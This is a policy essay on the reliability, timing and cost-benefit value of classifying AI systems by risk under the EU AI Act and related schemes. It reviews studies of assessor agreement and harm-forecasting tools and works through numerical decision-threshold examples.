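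Language models can also be too lenient. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on judging compliance with the Act, which is a different task from assigning a risk class, and compared their scores for 120 excerpts with those of human experts. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 mini gave a higher compliance score than the typical expert for 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one for 1.7%. A company that used such models both to assign a risk class and to judge compliance might overestimate its duties and then overestimate how well it had met them.

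Many small companies are more likely to use a free online checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these, mostly questionnaires without AI. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers found inconsistent and irreproducible results, and reports that gave a plausible risk label without establishing the facts behind it. They consider the checkers useful only for early orientation and warn that they can create a false sense of compliance.

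The software that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested has a more promising design. A language model extracts facts from a system's documentation, with a quotation for each. A person can correct these facts before a fixed script works out the class. If two people get different classes, they can at least see which fact they disagree about. But documentation often lacks the facts. For the résumé-ranking tool, 38 of the 44 facts that the script can use remained unknown.

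### The incentive to classify one's own product low

Providers have a financial reason to prefer a low class, whereas the assessors in most of these studies had nothing to gain from either answer. appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product. Median funding for startups in the three classes was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, so one high-risk product could use up roughly a tenth to a fifth of the money a typical startup had raised. A high-risk classification could also put off customers. Before the Act was adopted, vendors told appliedAI that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk.

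The 2023 study assumed the opposite, that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to stay out of trouble, and the Act does allow fines for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. A large company with a legal department and a reputation to protect may well behave like that. I doubt that a startup with a year's money left would, because it would certainly have to pay for compliance but might never be fined.

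The financial incentive to classify a system as low-risk probably matters most in unclear cases. Few providers could pass off an applicant-ranking tool as low-risk. But a provider of maintenance software can honestly believe that its product is not a safety component, and it has a strong financial incentive to believe so. Errors can therefore lean toward lower risk classes even when providers are honest, so high agreement among disinterested experts would not guarantee good classifications in practice.

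None of these studies measured whether people lean towards the low-risk class when they classify their own systems. Schnitzer and colleagues came closest, since their participants classified projects from their own work, but the study had no correct answers to compare theirs with. A regulator could test this by drawing a random sample of systems that providers had declared exempt and giving the files, without the provider's conclusion, to two independent assessors.

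### Whether examples and guidelines help

Practitioners want examples. In the second part of the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, users opened definitions and worked examples more than any other help. Links to the legal text were the least useful. Only 9% of users clicked to get an expert's contact details, although in the questionnaire they rated having an expert available very highly. Perhaps most of them did not need an expert that day, or perhaps they liked knowing that help was available but were reluctant to ask for it.

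Guidance can clear up some of the doubtful cases. It was unclear in the 2023 study when a company that checks for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police. The Commission's draft guidelines now address that question, so two assessors who read them should agree more often about how to classify a tool used for these checks. The guidelines cannot help assessors agree about the battery software until its maker decides where it will be used.

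The decision tree results suggest that more structure may not always help. With the tree, agreement rose on the obvious cases and fell on the hard ones. With so few participants, both changes could be random, but a plausible explanation is that each extra question about a vague term gives people another chance to disagree. Examples also go out of date. The 2024 database is intended as a reference for companies looking for a similar system, but its classes come from drafts of the Act, and a company that copied one could miss an exemption it is entitled to.

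The Commission's guidelines contain many more examples than the participants in these studies had. A fair test would give the same 50 product files to two groups of assessors, one with the guidelines and one without, and include many files that resemble none of the examples.

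## Whether assessors can foresee harms and benefits early

A class assigned early rests on a forecast of the system's effects, so it can only be as good as that forecast. Two assessors can agree on a system's class and both overlook the harm it later causes. Studies of assessment methods usually measure whether people list more effects, or effects that raters find more plausible, and rarely check those effects against what happened afterwards.

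A long list of possible harms can include most of those that later occur and still be of little use. Suppose a team lists 30 possible harms of a hiring tool, and the tool later causes five harms, four of them on the list. The team foresaw 80% of the harms, but only 13% of its warnings came true. A list of 300 might have included all five, but no team could prepare for 300 harms. However, a warning that does not come true may still have been useful, because the team may have prevented the harm.

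### Listed risks and recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers write down with recorded incidents. It draws on 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template's default text in place. The remaining 9,668 cards, 2% of the total, described 2,863 distinct risks.

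They then sorted three collections into the same categories: all 37,401 risks that developers mentioned, counting repeats; 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks; and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors work from media reports.

| Category | Developers | Research frameworks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failure | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
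| Malicious use, including fraud and manipulation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failure, which account for about half of the incidents, and little about misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from Canadian immigrants. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which arguably covers the scam but is too vague to help anyone prevent it. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts underestimate such harms because these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

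Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlook malicious use too, but the evidence is weaker. The gap is only five percentage points, and part of it may come from the labelling, because people labelled the risks in the research frameworks while a language model labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested the language model on the frameworks, it put 32 risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere, about 3% of the list. The same tendency would inflate the figure for incidents. This tendency cannot explain the much larger gap for developers, because the language model labelled their risks as well.

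These percentages measure how much emphasis each risk receives, but a developer who mentions fraud once and bias ten times has still foreseen fraud. Copying also distorts the developers' figures, because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and a popular model's warnings are counted again whenever someone reuses its card. The incidents involve systems, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray, that are quite unlike most of those the cards describe. The study therefore cannot show whether any developer correctly predicted what their own model would do. That would require comparing individual models' cards with what those models later did.

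Rao and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage may skew incident databases, and that slow harms to society are less likely to make the news. Suppose deepfakes cause 100 frauds and hiring tools cause 100 unfair rejections. Journalists might report 20 of the frauds but only two of the rejections, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they failed. Fraud would then make up about 91% of the recorded incidents. Compared with that record, a developer who worried equally about both harms would seem to underestimate fraud.

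### What researchers wrote about their own work

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analysed the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words, and 10% of authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The rate was 25% among theory papers, which is reasonable because the organisers had allowed opting out for work with no foreseeable application. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative".

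*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 such statements. Some researchers discussed a specific use of their work, such as parole decisions. Others named a broad field without explaining the effect, or wrote that the impact depended entirely on the application. Some mentioned only benefits. The paper also cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement.

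Authors had little reason to write better statements. The organisers had sent conflicting messages about whether ethical concerns could lead to rejection, so admitting a serious harm might have hurt a paper's chances of acceptance, while a vague paragraph was safe. The weak statements are therefore probably better evidence of authors' incentives than of their ability to foresee harm. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether authors discussed negative effects.

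Six years later, someone could test the authors' foresight by taking the 2020 papers whose methods became widely used and checking which of the resulting harms and benefits the authors had named in their statements.

### Whether forms improve the list

Assessment forms change what people write, partly by suggesting the answers. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 students worked in teams during an 80-minute class to assess an imagined video chatbot. Each team used one of three forms: Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's template or one from the US government's council of chief information officers. Half the teams assessed the chatbot as a general-purpose product, and half as a tool for first-round job interviews. Afterwards, half of the students changed their answer about which value was most urgent to protect. Some raised effects that no student had listed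 beforehand, such as job losses, and more students proposed specific remedies than before.

The concerns students added closely matched the questions on their forms. Five students who had used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody with another form did. Several who had used the US form added effects on children, which only that form covers. A question on a form can help a team notice a harm, but the team may overlook harms the form doesn't cover.

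Many students also found that they knew too little to answer, because the product existed only as a one-paragraph idea. Some questions, for example about the role of humans in the product, allowed only one answer when several were still possible. These problems apply to early assessment in general, though professionals would have known more about hiring than the students did. The study had no group that discussed the product without a form, so the discussion itself may explain some of the changes.

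### Whether software improves the list

The tool AHA! combines each group of people a system may affect with each kind of error it may make, then has people and a language model describe the consequences. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) used it to generate 4,113 examples of harm for five systems, including a hiring tool. People and the language model tended to suggest different harms, and together they produced a more varied list than either did alone. In interviews with nine responsible-AI professionals, participants found harms they believed they would not have thought of on their own.

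But 4,113 examples is more than 800 per system. At two minutes each, a team would need about 27 hours to read the examples for one product. The professionals saw this problem too, noting that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with reviewing them.

*Farsight* (2024) reports a randomised study of a similar tool with 42 staff at Google. Participants first listed the harms of an email summariser unaided. They then assessed a different system using either one of two versions of the tool or existing written guidance, before listing the harms of an article summariser unaided. Those who had used the tool listed 2.4 or 3.0 more harms than they had at first, depending on the version, while those who had used the guidance listed about the same number.

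Many participants had first focused on technical failures and learned to think about who would use the software and for what. Farsight sometimes suggested that HR departments might use a system that detects toxic text to screen job applicants. Participants usually had not expected this use, which would probably put the system in the EU's high-risk class.

Seven raters, including four of the study's authors, judged the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which method had produced them. The raters hardly agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. People had listed more harms and the average ratings did not change significantly, but with so little agreement, a real difference in quality could easily have gone undetected. If experienced raters cannot agree on which harms are likely, a list's average rating is poor evidence of foresight.

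Herdel and colleagues compared ExploreGen's list of 138 facial recognition uses with published research. The list had counterparts for 96% of the 75 uses they found in the literature. This coverage of known uses helps newcomers, but it does not test whether the tool can predict new ones. The 12 developers in the study, who did not see the tool's risk classes, considered most uses only slightly to moderately risky for society, although the tool had classed more than half as high-risk or prohibited. Interviews with some of them suggested that developers usually receive a defined use to build, so they may join a project after someone has already chosen the use that determines its risk class.

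Other tools start from past events. According to *RiskLens* (2026), BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, and Farsight retrieves incident reports that resemble the user's instructions to the AI. These examples really happened, but because they come from the news, they are skewed towards harms that journalists notice.

### AI help for groups

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested AI help for group brainstorming. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the effects of either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the groups had an AI assistant that could offer hints, add ideas, sort them and find related incidents.

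| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| **Total** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |

Outside raters judged the chatbot risks from groups with AI to be more plausible, probable and severe, but no more original. For kidney allocation, AI made no significant difference on most measures, though raters judged the mitigations somewhat more effective. The paper reports a 22% increase in ideas about kidney allocation, but the counts in its table give 41%. The assistant thus helped less with the specialised medical system, which the researchers had chosen as their high-risk case. Only three chatbot groups and two kidney groups used AI, so one talkative group could account for much of the difference.

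Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people identified themselves were more often about society and the long term, while those the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could or could not do. Developers' model cards also emphasize what the model can and cannot do, so an AI assistant may mainly add more risks of the kind developers already cover. One participant felt that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

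### Foreseeing benefits

A team that lists only a system's harms cannot tell whether they are worth accepting, yet official forms often treat benefits briefly or leave them out. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment covers only harms, while Canada's questionnaire at least includes a question about the reasons for automating.

To examine both harms and benefits, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues had a language model generate 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, classify them under the EU AI Act, and match them to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health and reduced inequality (*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, 2024). After correcting the classes by hand, they counted 80 uses as high-risk. Many of these, such as wristbands that monitor elderly people and warn of health problems, promised gains in health, safety or equality. The low-risk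 uses mainly helped the environment. A company that dropped every high-risk idea would therefore lose some of the most valuable ones.

Assessors agreed less about benefits than about risks. Three people with legal backgrounds judged each use. All three chose the same risk class for 48% of the uses but the same goals for only 11%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because they chose from three risk classes but could select several of 17 goals.

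A larger problem is that assessors can state a system's goal without forecasting its benefits. The claim that a wristband promotes good health, for example, leaves open how many people will be healthier, by how much and compared with what. Developers could make such a claim about almost any project. Constantinides and colleagues credited even the one use they classed as unacceptable, camera surveillance in public spaces, with keeping public order. Their proposed checklist has sections for the intended use, data, risks, mitigations and legal compliance, but none for benefits.

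Listing benefits may also make people more comfortable with a project without improving it. In workshops run by Govers and colleagues, groups that used AI to assess a chatbot listed 2.3 times as many benefits as groups without AI, but only 1.2 times as many risks. Afterwards they were less anxious and more willing to recommend the chatbot, scoring their willingness at 2.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.97. They had also found more mitigations, which may have justified their more favourable view, but these were only notes on a board and had not made the chatbot safer.

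In the classroom study, by contrast, students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5 and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94, perhaps because the forms dealt mainly with harm. People's overall judgement may therefore depend on whether an exercise focuses on harms or benefits. Neither study could show whose judgement was better, because neither followed a real product into use.

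Assessors can also identify benefits by asking what would happen if nobody built the system. *Particip-AI* (2024), a survey of the public, included this question, and the answers helped predict whether participants supported developing a use. Participants also mentioned economic harm far more often than developers do. It came up in 32.5% of their answers about misuse and unintended effects, while under 2% of the risk mentions on model cards concern social, economic or environmental harm. However, the two studies categorize harms differently.

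Assessors should describe a benefit as specifically as a harm. "Improves hiring" can justify any ranking tool, but a claim such as "saves recruiters ten hours per vacancy without reducing the share of qualified applicants who get an interview" can be checked after launch. The specific claim also makes clear that the employer gains the time, while applicants bear the risk that a smaller share of qualified people get interviews.

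### The UK's exam grades of 2020

A-level exams largely determine which university British students can attend. When the exams were cancelled in 2020 because of Covid-19, the UK government used an algorithm to predict students' grades. Buçinca and colleagues report that 40% of students received lower grades than expected and that the algorithm disproportionately affected poorer students. Thousands protested in August, and the government retracted the grades.

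To limit hindsight bias, the table below assumes only what a team would have known when it started: there would be no exams, an algorithm would predict the grades, and university places would depend on those grades. Any prediction that depends on the algorithm's details is stated conditionally.

| Effect | Could a team have foreseen it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Students get grades without sitting exams | Yes, this was the purpose | They did, but the government retracted the grades |
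| Some students get lower grades than they would have earned | Yes, because every prediction method makes errors | 40% got lower grades than expected |
| Poorer students suffer more | Yes, if the algorithm relied on schools' past results, which would pull down strong students at weak schools | They did |
| Many people appeal at once | Yes, because so much depended on the grades | Students, families and teachers scrambled to appeal |
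| Universities get unexpected numbers of students | Only by asking what would happen if grades changed after publication | Universities struggled to adjust |
| Protests force a reversal | Anger was foreseeable, but hardly its result | They did |

A team could have foreseen most of these kinds of harm, but not worked out the 40% from the idea alone. Once the algorithm had produced grades, anyone with the expected grades could have compared the two before students saw their results. The early list of harms would have been most useful for deciding what to measure in that comparison.

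The table still makes this imaginary team look better at foreseeing harms than a real team would be, because most of the rows come from an account of what went wrong. A real team would also have listed harms that are not in that account, such as hackers altering grades or a leak of students' data, and might have spent its time on those. Foreseeing the harms in the table would not have been enough to settle the decision either. Exams were cancelled and any substitute would have been unfair to somebody, so the team would have had to forecast the harms of the alternatives too.

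A fairer test would hide the outcomes from assessors. Researchers could give them the early design documents of many systems, only some of which later caused incidents, and ask for the probability of each possible effect. If the assessors were good forecasters, about one in five of the effects they gave a 20% chance would have occurred. Language models could be tested fairly only on systems whose effects became known after the models were trained, because their training data may include reports of well-known incidents.

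## How accurate and how early a classification must be to be worth making

A risk classification based on an imperfect forecast can still be useful. How much error is tolerable depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake and on how the classification changes what people do.

### When to act on a class

A risk class is useful only if it changes what someone does. If a company would test its hiring tool for bias whatever the class, the class adds nothing to that decision. Doctors reason the same way about diagnostic tests. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test*, a paper on rural Burkina Faso, points out that a test costs money and makes sense only if its result may change the treatment. Where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever alone justifies treating a child, because the disease can kill and the treatment is fairly cheap.

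For AI systems, the rule is to mitigate when

**probability of harm given the class × share of the loss removed × loss > cost of mitigation**

Mitigation is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost, which should include lost benefits, for example from delaying a useful product. The expected loss prevented is the probability of harm multiplied by the loss that mitigation would remove. Mitigation is therefore worthwhile when the probability of harm is higher than the cost of mitigation divided by the removable loss. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces this kind of threshold in medicine to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975.

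### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A regulator oversees 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 would each cause a loss of 1,000. Mitigation costs 50 per system and removes 60% of the loss, so it saves 600 on a harmful system and nothing on a harmless one. Mitigation is worth its cost when the probability that a system is harmful exceeds a threshold of 50 ÷ 600, or about 8.3%.

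Without classification, every system has a 10% chance of being harmful, which is above the threshold, so mitigating everything is slightly better than doing nothing. Mitigation costs 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 and leaves a loss of 100 × 400 = 40,000, for a total of 90,000, compared with 100,000 for doing nothing.

Now suppose that assessors classify the systems early, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.15:

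1. They flag 80 of the 100 harmful systems and 135 of the 900 harmless ones, 215 in all.
2. Mitigating these costs 215 × 50 = 10,750.
3. The 80 harmful systems they flagged still cause a loss of 80 × 400 = 32,000.
4. The 20 they missed cause a loss of 20 × 1,000 = 20,000.
5. The total is 62,750.

Classification is useful here because it separates systems that call for different actions. Among flagged systems, 37% (80 of 215) are harmful, which is well above the threshold, compared with 2.5% (20 of 785) of the others, which is well below it. Mitigating only the flagged systems saves 27,250 compared with mitigating all of them, or about 27 per system classified. If classifying a system costs more than that, the regulator would do better to mitigate all the systems without classifying them.

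| Policy | Systems mitigated | Cost of mitigation | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigate none | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Mitigate all | 1,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Mitigate flagged systems (0.8 and 0.15) | 215 | 10,750 | 52,000 | 62,750 |
| Mitigate flagged systems (0.5 and 0.3) | 320 | 16,000 | 70,000 | 86,000 |
| Mitigate half the flagged systems (0.8 and 0.15) | 107.5 | 5,375 | 76,000 | 81,375 |
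| Mitigate flagged systems (perfect classification) | 100 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |

The fourth row shows a weak classification that misses half the harmful systems and flags 30% of the harmless ones. It saves only 4,000, or 4 per system, compared with mitigating everything. If it caught only 40% of the harmful systems and still flagged 30% of the harmless ones, the total would be 91,500, and the regulator would do better to ignore the classification and mitigate everything.

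In the fifth row, the classification is as good as in the third, but people mitigate only half of the flagged systems, chosen at random. This loses half of the 37,250 that the classification could have saved compared with doing nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss when somebody uses the information optimally. An organisation that ignores half of its high-risk labels gets much less than that value, and a rule that somebody must act on the labels may help it more than better forecasts.

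Even perfect classification would be worth only 45 per system here, because mitigation removes only part of the loss. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) similarly treats the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the value of a pilot. It recommends against a pilot if the information the pilot can actually provide is worth less than the pilot costs, unless there is another reason to run it.

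The example also shows how to trade one error against the other. Missing a harmful system costs 550 (the 600 that mitigation would have saved, minus its cost of 50), while a false alarm costs 50. Because there are nine times as many harmless systems, one percentage point of sensitivity is worth 550 and one percentage point of the false-positive rate costs 450. Assessors should therefore accept more false alarms to catch more harmful systems, as long as the false-positive rate rises by less than about 1.2 points for each point of sensitivity gained.

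These sensitivities refer to actual harm. But tests of automated classifiers have mostly compared their labels with those of human reviewers, so the published scores cannot be used directly in this calculation.

### How common harm has to be

A classification that is valuable for one group of systems can be useless for another with a different share of harmful systems. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were harmful, assessors with the same error rates would flag 8 of them along with 148.5 harmless ones on average. Only 5% of the flagged systems would be harmful, which is below the 8.3% threshold, so mitigating even those would not be worthwhile. If 400 were harmful, 14% of the unflagged systems would be harmful, which is above the threshold, so the regulator should mitigate all 1,000 systems.

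With these error rates, a system's risk class can change the best action only if between about 1.7% and 27.9% of systems are harmful. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two corresponding thresholds in medicine, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A costly test narrows the range between them.

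If nearly every system in a category needs the same safeguard, a long assessment to decide whether to require it wastes money. This is an argument for listing some uses in advance, as the EU does, instead of assessing every product in detail. Detailed assessment is more useful for a mixed category, such as maintenance software, which may or may not have a safety function.

Using one threshold for all systems is a simplification. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* lets the benefits, harms and costs of treatment vary between patients, so each patient has their own threshold. Similarly, a bias test that costs 50 could be worthwhile for a tool that ranks thousands of applicants but not for one that ranks twenty, even if both tools are equally likely to discriminate.

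### Early against late classification

Assessors who wait until a system is nearly finished have more evidence, but changing the system usually costs more by then. Suppose a classification made just before release has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Among 1,000 systems, 100 of them harmful, assessors would flag 95 harmful systems and 45 harmless ones, 140 in all. With a remaining loss of 400 for each harmful system flagged and 1,000 for each one missed, the total would be 95 × 400 + 5 × 1,000 = 43,000.

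If late mitigation still cost 50 per system, waiting would total 43,000 + (140 × 50) = 50,000, less than the 62,750 total for early classification. Waiting is better only if late mitigation costs less than (62,750 − 43,000) / 140, or about 141 per system, which is about 2.8 times the cost of early mitigation.

Delay raises the cost of some measures more than others. Adding a notice for job applicants costs about the same in the last week of development as in the first. Replacing the training data may cost far more late in development, since the team has to train and test the model again. A team can therefore decide about the data early and leave the notice until later.

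The break-even figure assumes that late mitigation works as well as early mitigation. If late mitigation removed only 40% of the loss, the remaining loss would be 95 × 600 + 5,000 = 62,000, and late mitigation would have to cost less than about 5 per system to be the better choice. If assessors waited until after launch and a tenth of the loss had already occurred, the break-even cost would fall from 141 to about 100.

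A regulator could also mitigate the 215 systems flagged early, then have assessors recheck the other 785 just before release. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the assessors would catch 19 of the 20 missed systems and flag about 38 harmless ones. At a late mitigation cost of 100 per system, this would prevent 11,400 in harm and cost 5,725 in mitigation, saving 5,675, or about 7 per system reassessed.

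That is not much, so the choice of which systems to reassess matters. Suppose that 78 of the 785 systems have changed since the first round, including 10 of the 20 that were missed. Reassessing only those 78 would save about 4,400, or 57 per system.

### What should trigger a new classification

A change should trigger a new classification if it could plausibly move the system across a threshold. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include companies and regulators, works through examples. The first three rows below involve a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and the last involves a general-purpose assistant.

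| What changes | Example | Why the old class may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The retailer also uses the tool to evaluate staff for promotion | It now influences a different decision |
| Users or people affected | The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Nobody may have tested it for those jobs |
| Data | The retailer adds performance reviews and attendance records | The model was not trained or validated on them |
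| Autonomy | The assistant can plan and use other software | It may take part in high-risk decisions without anyone deciding that it should |

A change in settings can matter too. If the retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off or changes the scoring weights, different people get interviews even though the code and training data have not changed.

EU law covers some of these changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose (European Commission, *Article 43*). A change of operating system or software architecture is one example (European Commission, *Recital 128*). Systems that keep learning may change without a new assessment if the provider specified and assessed those changes beforehand. Providers can therefore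 usefully reduce later reassessments by testing more planned changes in the first one, but this becomes a loophole if they only list the changes.

These rules mainly concern systems that are already high-risk. A system classified as low-risk can gradually come into high-risk use without any clear event marking the change. In one of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general AI assistant, and HR staff start using it to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates. Nobody changes the software or formally decides to use it for hiring.

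Small updates can also add up. If each of twelve monthly updates lowered the rate at which a tool shortlists women by 1%, the rate would be 11% lower after a year, although no single update looked important. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns about the added burden. Otherwise, it would not require reassessment after routine updates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and they would benefit from that approach. The concern about burden is still reasonable, because a provider that has to repeat an assessment after every improvement may make fewer improvements.

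Assessing one system at a time may not be enough, as another of CERRE's examples shows. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they get worse afterwards. The second system's alarm thresholds are based on the first one's risk classes. An update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients could make the second one's alarms less reliable. A new classification should cover connected systems as well as the one that changed.

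Other schemes combine triggers with a schedule. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after significant modifications to systems developed or bought since April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or operate in a rapidly changing environment. California requires businesses to review their privacy risk assessments at least every three years or after a material change, according to LexBlog.

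### What repeated classification costs

Few figures separate the cost of classifying a system from the cost of the duties that follow. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in 2025, estimates that a typical business would pay $6,058 to $65,312 initially, then $20,431 a year. These figures combine the costs of cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and rules on automated decisions. The agency puts the benefits over ten years at $282 billion and the costs at $4.8 billion, but the benefit it quantified is a reduction in cybercrime, so the estimate can't show how much harm from automated decisions the rules would prevent.

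*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that the state's analysis of automated decisions assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. If one unit in the worked example were $1,000, so that a harmful system caused a million dollars of loss, early classification would be worth $27,250 per system. If classification alone cost as much as the state assumed, it could use up the whole benefit. For a system that could do only a tenth as much damage, the cost would far exceed the benefit.

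*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes a test under which an evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. Besides money, the burden can include disrupting a model's deployment or giving outsiders access to sensitive components. By this test, a short check of what has changed should replace a full reassessment whenever both would find the same problems.

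### The Oxford proposal for repeated tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying advanced AI models repeatedly, from before training until after release. The memo, which came out of an expert meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines tiers by expected harm and ties safeguards to each tier at every stage. In the table, pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and post-training is the later phase that shapes its behaviour.

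| Stage | Basis for the tier | What the tier can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Forecast from compute, data and model design | Protection against theft; plans for later safeguards |
| During pretraining | Tests of unfinished versions | Extra precautions if the model exceeds the forecast |
| After pretraining | Tests of the base model, plus information on planned improvements and threats | Safeguards during post-training |
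| After post-training | New tests with safeguards in place | More safeguards, or a decision about release |
| After release | New threats, or new ways to make the model more capable | New safeguards for a model already in use |

The first classification is the least certain, but it can help protect a model from being stolen during training, and no later classification can undo a theft. The last classification covers risks that rise even though the developer has changed nothing, for example because somebody discovers a new way around the model's safeguards.

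Caputo and colleagues do not estimate what this would cost. To save work after release, they suggest testing one model from a group of similar older ones, but note that researchers first need to find out whether similar models respond alike to new techniques. Developers can also vary the depth of each round of evaluation. One company's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) sets separate trigger points for lighter and full evaluations.

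### Whether an early low class creates false assurance

An early low-risk classification may do harm by making people less careful. A team told at the idea stage that its system is low-risk might skip tests it would otherwise have run, and a buyer might take the label as proof of safety. If this happened in the worked example, the 20 harmful systems that assessors missed would each cause a loss of more than 1,000.

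Whether the objection succeeds depends on the size of this effect. The better early classification saves 27,250 compared with mitigating everything and misses 20 systems, so false assurance would have to add about 1,360 to the loss from each missed system, more than doubling it, to cancel the saving. The weaker classification saves only 4,000 and misses 50 systems, so an increase of 80 per missed system, or 8%, would be enough. The objection is therefore strongest against rough early classifications, which teams make when they know least.

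Canada's rule that unknown answers get the lowest score makes this worse. The secretariat wants more frequent reviews at the higher levels, so a project that is at Level I only because its team didn't know the answers may be reviewed least often.

Caputo and colleagues would put borderline models in the higher tier, using safety buffers that grow with measurement error and the severity of the risk. In the worked example, a buffer that raised sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.9 and the false-positive rate from 0.15 to 0.25 would lower the total from 62,750 to 61,750 and halve the number of harmful systems with a reassuring label. If the false-positive rate rose to 0.30 instead, the buffer would raise the total to 64,000 and would be worth using only if false assurance was a real problem.

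A label that specifies the uses it covers is less likely to mislead than the label "low-risk" alone. Numbers can also give false reassurance. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a way to assess changes to AI agents, warns that a company could choose a definition of loss or a safety margin that favours approval. It recommends setting both before anyone sees the results, and giving decision-makers a range that reflects any unresolved uncertainty.

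### What the model leaves out

The example treats the loss from each harmful system as known, but assessors can include only harms they have thought of. Increasing the allowance for surprises doesn't help them identify which systems will cause any. A bias test detects only the kinds of bias it was designed to detect, but monitoring complaints and keeping the old process available can limit harms that nobody predicted. These last two safeguards are close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, and the formula undervalues them if it includes only foreseen losses.

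The formula also counts everyone's losses, but the company that pays for mitigation may bear few of them. A system flagged in the first classification has a 37% chance of being harmful, so mitigation prevents an expected loss of 0.37 × 600, or about 223, at a cost of 50. If the company bears only 10% of the loss and applicants bear the rest, it saves about 22 by spending 50 and has no financial reason to act. It would need to bear at least 22% of the loss to break even. Below that share, an accurate classification won't change the company's decision unless it has another reason to act, such as a legal duty, a fine or concern for the applicants.

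People who agree on the probabilities may still weigh the losses differently. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues point out that the original medical model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences. With AI, the person who chooses the threshold is often not the person at risk. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation, not private companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable.

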